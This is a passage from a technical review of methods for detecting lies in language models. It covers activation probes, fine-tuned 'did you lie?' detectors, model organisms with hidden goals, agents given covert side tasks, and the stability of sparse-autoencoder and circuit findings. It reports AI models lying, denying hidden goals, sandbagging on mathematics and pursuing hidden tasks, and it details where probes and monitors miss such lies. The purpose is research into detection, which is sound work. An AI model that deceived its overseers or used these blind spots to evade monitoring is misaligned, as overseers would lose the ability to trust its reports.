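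Training isn't the cause of every failure either. When the researchers put the gender instructions back into the prompt of an ordinary Qwen model, the instruction probe was still at chance in balanced accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same prompted lies, so training is a more likely cause of its decline. This comparison covers only the gender organisms.

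### Detectors that answer "did you lie?"

Earlier detectors may have failed because they learned from lies that the models hadn't written themselves. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with models' own lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August. They created 12 settings in which models deny abilities, agree with a user's mistake, contradict known facts or give false reasons for an answer. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma 3 models to classify whether they had lied in a transcript. These detectors are whole language models, not probes on activations.

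Fine-tuning a model to detect lies raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in its training data. Its AUROC on other types was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Combining more types in training didn't help. A detector trained on one false claim of inability could recognize another, but training on factual lies didn't carry over to role-play. Similar wording and format predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lying did.

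They suggest three reasons, two of which concern the labels. A model may change its answer to agree with a user by reflex, without intending to mislead. A role may change what the model treats as true, so the detector learns to recognize a change of context. Or the model may not know why it gave its answer. In one setting, a star marked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model chose that option but justified its choice by the subject matter. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the star's influence, the model is inventing a plausible reason, and fine-tuning can't teach it to report a lie it has no record of.

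The researchers changed about a quarter of their labels after GPT-5 reviewed them. They chose GPT-5 as the judge because it agreed best with a human annotator, but the annotator had checked only about ten examples per category. Agreement on eight of ten examples is compatible with a true agreement rate from 44% to 97%.

However, random mistakes in the labels can't explain the poor transfer if they were about as common in every type of lie, because a detector can reach 0.95 only if such mistakes are rare. Systematic mistakes could explain it. If the label "lie" really meant "agreed with the user" in one setting and "claimed to be unable" in another, a detector could learn the rule in one setting almost perfectly and still fail in the other.

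### A larger dataset and more complex probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much more positive results in October 2026. They used a dataset of contextual falsehoods called FIBS and estimated, by checking it with another model, that about 0.7% of its labels were wrong. They trained four kinds of probe on it. Two average the results of separate classifiers at six layers; one uses linear classifiers and the other uses small neural networks. The third summarizes how activations vary together over the tokens of an answer. The fourth, called "axial", is a small transformer that combines information across both tokens and layers. For the largest Qwen model they tested, the probe with linear classifiers has about 25,000 adjustable numbers and the axial probe has over 7 million.

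They applied these probes to AI agents doing office and computing tasks. Some agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden task the user hadn't requested. The best probe separated actions taken after the hidden task began from other actions with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

This misbehavior was instructed, and the instruction was in the agent's context, where it could affect the activations. The monitors did not have access to it. A probe that detected only the instruction would still have done much worse, because the researchers counted an agent's actions before it began the hidden task as honest. For the largest Qwen agent, the honest steps were 11,021 from fully honest runs and 5,875 from before the hidden task began. Such a probe would rank the misbehavior above the first group but tie it with the second, for an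 AUROC of about 0.83. A probe could do better if it also detected how far the agent had got, since the misbehavior always comes later.

The answers that Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions are closer to spontaneous lying, because nobody told the models to lie in the prompt. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, the researchers left out the 81% to 92% of answers that a judge rated as neither clearly false nor clearly truthful. The honest answers for each model also came from between 2 and 22 questions, so there is less independent evidence than the number of answers suggests.

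They also tested eight organisms with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. Each probe had to distinguish an organism's denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. As a baseline, the researchers asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes".

| Hidden goal or behavior | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, asking the model | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
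|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents AI safety citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Does badly on mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Recommends one cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
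| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

The probe generalized well from contextual falsehoods to most of these lies, but so did the model's answer probabilities, which require no access to activations. On the agents, the best probes caught more misbehavior than this baseline. For hidden goals, the results give little reason to think that probing activations reveals more than asking the model directly.

The failure on mathematics illustrates the ground-truth problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right, because in that context the organism may not believe it has the goal. In its reasoning, the organism tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, not that it does. A different tool for reading activations also did worst on this organism. When the researchers first had the organism answer a mathematics question badly and then asked about its goal, the AUROC rose to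 0.93.

Yet they had kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the hidden goal. They accept this as evidence of belief for the other organisms but question it for the one where the probe fails. The improvement after an example could also arise because denying the behavior then contradicts the bad answer already in the conversation, which makes the denial more like the falsehoods in FIBS. When a probe and a label conflict about a belief, researchers need independent evidence to decide between them, and here they have very little.

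The organism that recommends a cloud company was trained to do so only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. When the prompt describes a free user, the organism behaves like the original model and denies having the goal if asked. For those denials, the probe's AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.75, and it flagged only 2%. If the model has no such goal in that context, its denial is honest and the probe is right not to flag it. But the result is still a failure for an auditor who tests only the free-user prompt, because the goal remains in the model and the probe gives no warning.

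### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between the studies comes from their use of different measures. Cooney and colleagues' main result is a balanced accuracy of 0.65 for their best probe, while FIBS reports AUROCs above 0.9. But a probe that catches 40% of lies with a false positive rate of 2% has a balanced accuracy of only about 0.69. Both studies found probes that separate lies from honest responses better than chance but miss most lies at a strict threshold.

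The axial probe still did better on comparable questions about the seven shared organisms, with a median AUROC of 0.94 against 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Here the axial probe read the denial without a follow-up question. When Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on a single layer, trained on the same FIBS data, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The probe's design therefore accounts for 0.08 or 0.09 of the 0.19 difference at the best layer, and for all of it at the worst. The training data, the questions, the choice of honest examples and the token at which the probe reads the activations could each explain some of the rest, but the researchers have not separated their effects. On the mathematics organism, the axial probe did slightly worse than the "Did you lie?" probe.

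The choice of model could also matter. The organisms in FIBS all came from the newer of the two Qwen models, while Cooney and colleagues averaged over both. Gemma 3 27B, which Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned, scores 10 on a general capability index, compared with 46 for the newer Qwen model. A more capable model may represent more clearly whether its own answer is true. In Anthropic's tests, asking Qwen3-235B about lies gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, higher than any fine-tuned Gemma detector did on new types of lie.

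Differences in labeling may explain some of the gap between FIBS and the Anthropic result. In FIBS, one rule defines a falsehood across all 28 families of data. GPT-5 also applied a single set of criteria to all of Anthropic's settings, but those criteria were broader, covering omissions, exaggerations and half-truths. The Anthropic researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels. A detector trained on FIBS may therefore have a clearer common property to learn.

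These results don't show whether FIBS probes would catch unprompted lies like those that gave AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.72. The agents had instructions, the model organisms had special training, and the political answers probably reflect choices by the models' developers. FAR.AI researchers worked on both studies, so running the new probes on the 271 and 122 unprompted lies would be a natural next test.

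### When a lie doesn't happen twice

All these comparisons label single outputs, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a lie one time and an honest answer the next. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work when correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise. The models recommended either the honest or the deceptive option, so the study measured advice about deception, not lying itself.

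For each dilemma, the researchers sampled five chains of reasoning and compared the first recommendation with the other four. Deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The same happened when the researchers reworded the dilemma or added random noise to the activations. They conclude that deception occupies smaller, less stable regions of the model's internal space, and that reasoning tends to move the model out of them.

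For resampling, though, some asymmetry is inevitable whenever honesty is more common. Suppose a model gives the deceptive answer to a dilemma with probability $p$, which differs between dilemmas and averages $\bar{p}$. The sequence "deceptive, then honest" is exactly as likely as "honest, then deceptive", so

$$\frac{\text{flip rate of deceptive answers}}{\text{flip rate of honest answers}} = \frac{1-\bar{p}}{\bar{p}}$$

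The models favored honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered without reasoning. At that rate, deceptive answers would flip four times as often as honest ones, regardless of the shape of the internal space. Better evidence for the geometric account comes from mixing the internal states of two runs that had reached the same decision. In Gemma 3 12B, the decision stayed the same along the whole path between the two states for all 192 honest pairs, but only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs.

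Whatever the cause, a single output is a poor basis for some labels. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 dilemmas honestly and is equally likely to lie or be honest on the other 40. One sample from each will contain about 20 lies, and the model would answer about half of those dilemmas honestly on a second try. Each label is correct for the text the model produced, so it can be used to test a probe that reads the finished answer, but it is less suitable for a probe that reads only the prompt. Even a probe that recovered every $p$ exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.875, because the random choice is unpredictable. This could be one reason Luikham found an AUROC of 0.60 for spontaneous lies at the last token of the prompt.

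Labels that compare two answers are more fragile. If a model picks one option 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two samples will differ 42% of the time even without pressure. A researcher who asks once neutrally and once under pressure may count these differences as lies. Hopkins and colleagues think this happened with many of their original labels for agreeing with the user. In one of the FIBS tests, the researchers kept a question only if the model gave the same neutral answer ten times out of ten. This filter is much safer, but ten matching answers show with 95% confidence only that the model gives that answer at least 74% of the time.

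Random variation also affects experiments that try to remove a lie. When Luikham steered the model away from fabrication, 97% of the previously fabricated responses became honest. Steering in random directions at the same strength made 35% of them honest. Without that control, the deception direction's effect would have looked larger than it was, because almost any disturbance, or perhaps just drawing another sample, could produce some of the same changes.

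The same instability can also give researchers cleaner data. If they sample a tempting prompt many times, they may get both lies and honest answers to it. A probe trained or tested on such pairs can't succeed by detecting something in the prompt.

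## Do the same features reappear when a sparse autoencoder is retrained?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features without labels, which is attractive when well-labeled examples of lying are scarce. Some researchers have hoped that an SAE would list everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that a complete list might let researchers check safety properties such as "a model will never lie".

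A definitive list of a model's features would have to come out the same every time an SAE is trained. But an SAE's loss, unlike that of a regularized logistic regression, has many local minima, and the random seed influences which one training reaches, so retraining can produce different features. A team that finds a deception feature in one SAE should therefore train another from a new seed and look for the feature there.

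### Matching features from two runs

The features in an SAE have no fixed order, so researchers have to pair them up before comparing two runs. They usually compare decoder directions, the directions that the SAE adds together to rebuild an activation vector. Suppose two small dictionaries have these cosine similarities:

| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Feature A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

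If each feature in run A is matched to the most similar feature in run B, A1 and A2 both match B1, and both count as found again at the usual cutoff of 0.7. If each feature in run B can be used only once, the pairing with the highest total similarity is A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and only A1 passes the cutoff. In real SAEs, the choice of matching method makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matches either way.

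The criterion for a match matters much more. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched directions can still differ considerably. Paulo and Belrose also compare encoder directions, which determine how strongly a feature responds to an activation vector. They count a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features that meet this criterion, along with two looser measures: the average best cosine and the share of features whose best cosine is above 0.7.

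The share of features that reappear can depend heavily on how strict the matching criterion is. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 83% of features, but only 29% also passed the cutoff of 0.7.

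### Why one study reports 30% and another 0.80

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these unshared features had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features that another would find.

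Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that high consistency is achievable and reported a score of 0.80 for SAEs on Pythia 160M. This score is the average absolute cosine over all one-to-one pairs, not the share of features that pass a cutoff. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80 and passes a cutoff of 0.7, or that 60% of pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and pass while the other 40% have a cosine of 0.575 and fail.

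The SAEs also differed in size. Song and colleagues used 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more across training runs. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings and reported the one with the highest consistency across three runs, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result. The two findings are compatible, but neither study looked at features for deception.

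### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Two runs show whether a feature reappeared once, but not how often it would. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a billion tokens of web text. They took one run as the reference and looked for a match for each of its features in the other $N = 95$ runs, at the cutoff of 0.7. If a feature had a match in $X$ runs, its estimated reappearance probability is

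$$\hat{p} = \frac{X}{N}$$

The average was about 0.75, but most features were close to one end of the scale. In these SAEs, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The other 38% were in between.

Studies with fewer seeds can easily misclassify those intermediate features. With three runs, a feature that reappears half the time has a one in four chance of appearing in both other runs and looking perfectly stable. With 95 comparisons, it has practically no chance of reappearing every time. A feature that never reappeared in those comparisons could still have a true reappearance probability of about 3%, by the rule of three.

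The researchers then tested how much each group matters by masking features, or setting their strengths to zero. They masked four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Masking the stable features still did far more damage, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word. In automatic explanations of the features, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

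This is reassuring about features that matter for ordinary text. But the damage is averaged over all tokens, so a feature that matters only in rare situations can look unimportant. If masking a feature raised the prediction loss by 5, a huge amount, but only on one token in ten million, the average loss would rise by 0.0000005.

The SAE's design also affects stability. The main experiment used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each token (here, $k = 64$) and don't penalize their size. The study compared these with standard SAEs, which penalize total strength, and with JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

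| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Almost never reappear | Almost always reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The standard design is the most stable but reconstructs the model's activations least accurately. Its penalty favors one of several equally accurate solutions, as with the vector $(3, 4)$ earlier, so runs agree. That solution isn't necessarily the one truest to the model. Song and colleagues found the opposite order, with TopK the most consistent, but their average includes features that are hardly ever active, and their standard SAEs had more of those.

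### Different directions in the same plane

A feature can fail to reappear even though both runs learned the same thing. Suppose a model's activations include a plane in which vectors point in all directions. Strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. Run A learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. They rebuild the vector $(3, 1.73)$ as follows:

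$$\text{Run A: } 4\,(1,\,0) + 2\,(-0.5,\,0.87) \approx (3,\,1.73)$$

$$\text{Run B: } 4\,(0.5,\,0.87) + 2\,(0.5,\,-0.87) \approx (3,\,1.73)$$

Both copies are exact apart from rounding, and both use two features with a total strength of 6, so the training objective has no reason to prefer either. Yet every direction in run A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbor in run B, a cosine of 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.7, none of the features reappears, although the plane is the same. (The measure of Song and colleagues would call these runs identical, because run B's directions are exactly opposite to run A's and it ignores the sign.)

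*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* presents evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for those of other runs nearly as well as for its own. The researchers also trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

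The artificial data show that a shared plane is enough to cause instability. As the researchers say, this doesn't show that a shared plane causes every case in a real model. The shared region in GPT-2 is also very large. By their measure, it has 59% to 65% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, or roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would capture, on average, 62.5% of a vector's squared length. Finding the same region again is therefore weak evidence that any particular concept in it would be found again.

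A deception probe that combines many features could work equally well on both runs in the plane example, because either run's features can be combined to produce the same direction. But a team's claim that one numbered feature is the model's deception feature would fail in the second run.

### When the most important features are the least stable

The masking experiments sampled stable and unstable features at random, but researchers usually rank features by how much damage removing each one causes, then study the top of the list. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models almost all of the top features depend on the seed. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a run with a different seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

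They traced this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that language models produce at certain tokens. These values cause over 93% of the variance in the affected models to lie along a single direction. One feature could represent that direction, but so could several features that each point partly along it, if their other components cancel out. The combination differs between training runs. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and makes the model perform worse, so the feature looks important.

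Only about 1% of features belong to these combinations, so the finding doesn't contradict the masking experiments. Across whole dictionaries, more important features tended to be slightly more reproducible, with a correlation of 0.11 to 0.19. The two Gemma 2 models tested, where one direction is less dominant, didn't have the problem.

Delisle and Tan largely fixed this problem by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving out of the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction worked about as well and requires no retraining. A team that has picked a "deception feature" by its effect on the model should at least check whether the feature points partly along that direction.

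### Does a matched feature do the same thing?

Two features with similar directions can still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested in vision models whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the original effect.

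Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. The lower figures are partly due to the one-to-one matching, which pairs every feature even if it has no good match. But Li's rule for predicting from directions whether a pair will pass requires cosines of at least 0.96 between decoders and 0.71 between encoders. The rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs on the first test images.

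The usual cutoff of 0.7 is much looser. Suppose two features with a cosine of 0.7 are active on exactly the same tokens. Even if the second has the ideal strength, the squared difference between what they add to the activations is

$$1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$$

relative to the squared size of the first, about twice the 0.25 that Li allows for the final effect. Later layers could shrink the difference, and language models may behave differently from image models. Still, a feature that "reappears" at 0.7 may not be interchangeable with the original, so researchers who want to edit a model should compare effects directly.

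### Rare features

A feature for deception would probably be active on few tokens, and there is some evidence that rare features are less stable. Barez and colleagues summarize the field this way: frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary. In the GPT-2 study, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Song and colleagues found a steady rise with frequency on Pythia 160M:

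| Active tokens per million | Number of features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Other results show a weaker link between how often a feature is active and whether it reappears. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared features that were active more often than features shared by all nine runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear in two others. Frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.61 on a small Pythia model and 0.49 on GPT-2, which is no better than guessing.

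Six statistics together raised the Pythia figure to 0.87. The best of them was the closeness of a feature's direction to its nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Features with close neighbors reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. Matched features tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so most of the matches were not accidental pairings with a neighboring direction.

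Such a predictor could save a team from training many SAEs, but not for very rare features, because the study excluded any feature active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or less than about once per 13,000 tokens.

Now take a concept that occurs on one token in ten million. In a billion training tokens, it appears

$$10^9 \times 10^{-7} = 100 \text{ times}$$

An average unstable feature in the GPT-2 study, by contrast, would be active about 1.8 million times. The "rare" features in that study are therefore about 18,000 times as common as this concept, so we can infer very little about it from their reappearance rates. If the concept is lying and the feature is active throughout a 50-token answer, 100 tokens amount to only two lies.

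An SAE may not learn a rare concept. Its dictionary holds a limited number of features, and training tends to favor directions that improve the reconstruction on millions of tokens over one that improves it on 100. Using artificial data, Song and colleagues found that the number of features an SAE devotes to a group of concepts grows roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4. A group ten times rarer would then get about 1/25 as many features.

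Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024, *Decoding Dark Matter*) cite Anthropic researchers' estimate that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They proposed specialized SAEs instead. For physics, they started with about 9,200 tokens of example text, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general collection, and trained an existing SAE further on the retrieved text. Its features then covered more of the rare physics vocabulary. They suggested deception as a possible use but didn't test it. The method needs examples to start from, and retrieving text similar to known lies would mostly find more lies of the same kinds.

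### More training data

Training an SAE on more data can make its features more reproducible even when it does little to improve how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. By most measures of reconstruction, the smaller runs came close to the large one. But for a variant of the TopK design, only 2%, 17% and 29% of features, respectively, strictly matched those of the large run, so good reconstruction is not evidence that features are reproducible.

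The two runs probably used the same seed, and the shares could be even lower with different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different dictionaries.

More data doesn't remove the instability either. In the GPT-2 study, the share of features that almost never reappear leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. That study and those by Paulo and Belrose and by Lim, Dasari and colleagues each used the same text in the same order for every run. A new team would probably use different text, and these experiments don't measure how much that would affect which features reappear.

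### Would a deception feature be stable?

Rarity and dependence on context both suggest that a deception feature would be unstable. But stable features more often represent broad meanings than fragments of words, and deception is a broad concept that appears often in novels, news and court reports. A feature for text *about* deception could easily be common and stable.

Safety researchers, however, need a feature that tracks a model's own lies. SAEs learn mostly from text that people wrote, and a model that reads about a betrayal isn't deceiving anyone, so its own lies may be almost absent from the SAE's training data. None of these studies measured how often such a feature reappears. One could do so by training 20 or more SAEs on a model known to lie, finding the feature in each that best tracks one set of lies, and comparing those features' directions and their activity on another set.

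### Features labeled "deception"

The difference between deception as a topic and the act of deceiving may explain the results of DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*. They tested 38 models in a scenario based on a party game, in which the model secretly leads one team and the other players demand to know which team it is on. A model that tells the truth will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once.

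The researchers then looked at SAE features that another language model had labeled by reading examples of text. On a Gemma 2 model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labeled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. Llama 3.3 70B kept lying when the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down. When they used the same tool to turn down a feature for bananas, the model did stop mentioning them.

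The researchers call these findings preliminary. They ran only 2 to 30 games per model, and a feature can be involved in lying even if changing it alone doesn't stop the lying. But the results are good evidence against trusting a feature's label without testing the feature on actual lies.

In another test, with 149 prompts about insider trading, unlabeled features did distinguish responses in which the model made the trade from refusals. The features that differed most between the two groups related to securities regulation, trade execution and quantities in structured data. These differences may only reflect that one group of responses contains a trade.

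Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) report a more positive result in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. A transcoder resembles an SAE but imitates the computation of part of a layer instead of copying activations. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They identified 112 "deception features" by following connections from words such as "hidden" and checking whether changing a feature's strength changed the answer.

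Weakening the ten most common of these features made the model reveal the word every time it had previously kept it secret. Strengthening them worked badly, making the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal it in half of the cases where it had hidden it. The reported p < 0.001 comes from a comparison with 100 groups of other features, which can't by itself give a p-value below about 0.01.

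The researchers used a single set of pre-trained transcoders and couldn't repeat the experiment on another, so it isn't known whether the most influential features would reappear if the transcoders were retrained with a new seed. Those features had to do with secrecy and obscuring information, so they may represent the instruction to keep a secret, and keeping a secret on request isn't lying.

Even if individual features are unreliable, a probe could use all of them together. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes on 131,072 SAE features from the same layer. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic regression trained on other lies and for one trained on half of each test set. The latter shows roughly how much information is available.

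| Type of lie | Raw, trained on other lies | SAE, trained on other lies | Raw, trained on same type | SAE, trained on same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribes itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Picks a different answer under harm pressure | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denies knowledge under harm pressure | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

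The SAE features gave no clear gain. The probes trained on other lies performed too poorly to reveal much difference, but the last two columns are also close, at much higher AUROCs. The SAE seems to keep most of the information about lying without making it easier to find. The study used one layer and one SAE and did no significance tests, so small differences in either direction mean little.

### Choosing features for stability

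One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. In the GPT-2 study, researchers pooled the features from many runs and built new dictionaries from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

Selecting for stability could backfire for rare behaviors, because it would discard a useful deception feature that turned up in only one run out of 20. A team could instead keep the features from all 20 runs and test each one on lies, but it would then be searching 20 times as many candidates. With eight lies, eight honest answers and the randomly active features of the earlier example, 20 dictionaries of 65,536 features each would contain about 20 features that, by chance, were active on every lie and no honest answer.

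## Are the components that attribution ranks highest really the most important?

SAE features can change when the SAE is retrained, but attention heads are fixed parts of the model. Attribution can still rank different heads highest on different datasets, because it estimates each head's importance from a limited number of prompts.

Several studies have named specific heads as responsible for lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switched off heads in two layers of a model and found that very few of the 64, including head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15, made much difference to its ability to lie. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched each head separately and found the largest effects in layers 13 to 15. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) selected between 8 and 128 heads, depending on the model.

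### From one prompt to a circuit

In symbols, the attribution score of a component $e$ on one prompt (patched run minus clean run) is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $x'$ is the matching prompt that supplies the replacement value, and $M_e(x)$ is the value of component $e$ on $x$. The component can be a head or a connection between two parts of the model. $Y$ measures the output, for example how much more likely the model is to output a lie than the truth. The score depends on both prompts, so changing $x'$ can change the score for the same component.

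A component's average score over a dataset estimates its mean effect on all prompts of that kind, and the components with the largest averages usually form the circuit.

Exact scores are expensive. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections by the usual count, and each needs two runs per prompt. A dataset of 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Most studies therefore use an approximation called attribution patching:

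$$S \approx (M_e(x') - M_e(x)) \cdot \nabla Y$$

The gradient $\nabla Y$ is the rate at which the output changes when the component's value changes slightly. A few runs give the gradients for all components at once, but the approximation assumes that each gradient stays constant as the component's value changes. Suppose the output is the square of a component's value, and patching moves that value from 1 to 3. The exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the value changes by 2, so the approximation gives 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. Some newer versions reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values.

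Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for connections in GPT-2 small on two simple language tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, so it would be about 5% of the mean for exact scores and 10% or more for approximate ones. That is precise enough to show that a connection has some effect, but not to rank two connections whose true averages differ by 3%.

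The cutoff makes such small differences matter. Suppose a method keeps the top 20 connections. Ten have clearly the largest effects, and the other ten come from a group of 40 with almost equal averages. Even if the scores hardly change between two datasets, the resulting circuits will share the first ten connections but, on average, only 2.5 of the others. They therefore share 12.5 of the 27.5 connections that appear in either circuit, an overlap of 0.45.

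### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues measured this overlap on three tasks with GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. In the "names" task, the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. In "verbs", it chooses a verb form to match a singular or plural noun, and in "years", it completes a span of years with a later year. The researchers repeated the search for a circuit on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. These are the average overlaps between pairs of circuits:

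| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verbs, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Verbs, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
| Verbs, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
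| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verbs comes from a circuit with a single connection. The last column covers fewer cases because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb prompts. In the five cases with all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse.

The bootstrap does much worse than new data, which is odd. The researchers' explanation is that the scores vary so much between prompts that the averages depend on which prompts the dataset contains. But a new dataset replaces every prompt, so if the datasets were the same size, both procedures should move the averages by about the same amount, with a standard error of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$.

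The bootstrap datasets may have been smaller, but the paper doesn't give the sizes. For Llama on names, the bootstrap circuits, when run alone, gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. A gap this large suggests that the experiments differed in more than the resampling method, so 0.561 and 0.790 may not be comparable.

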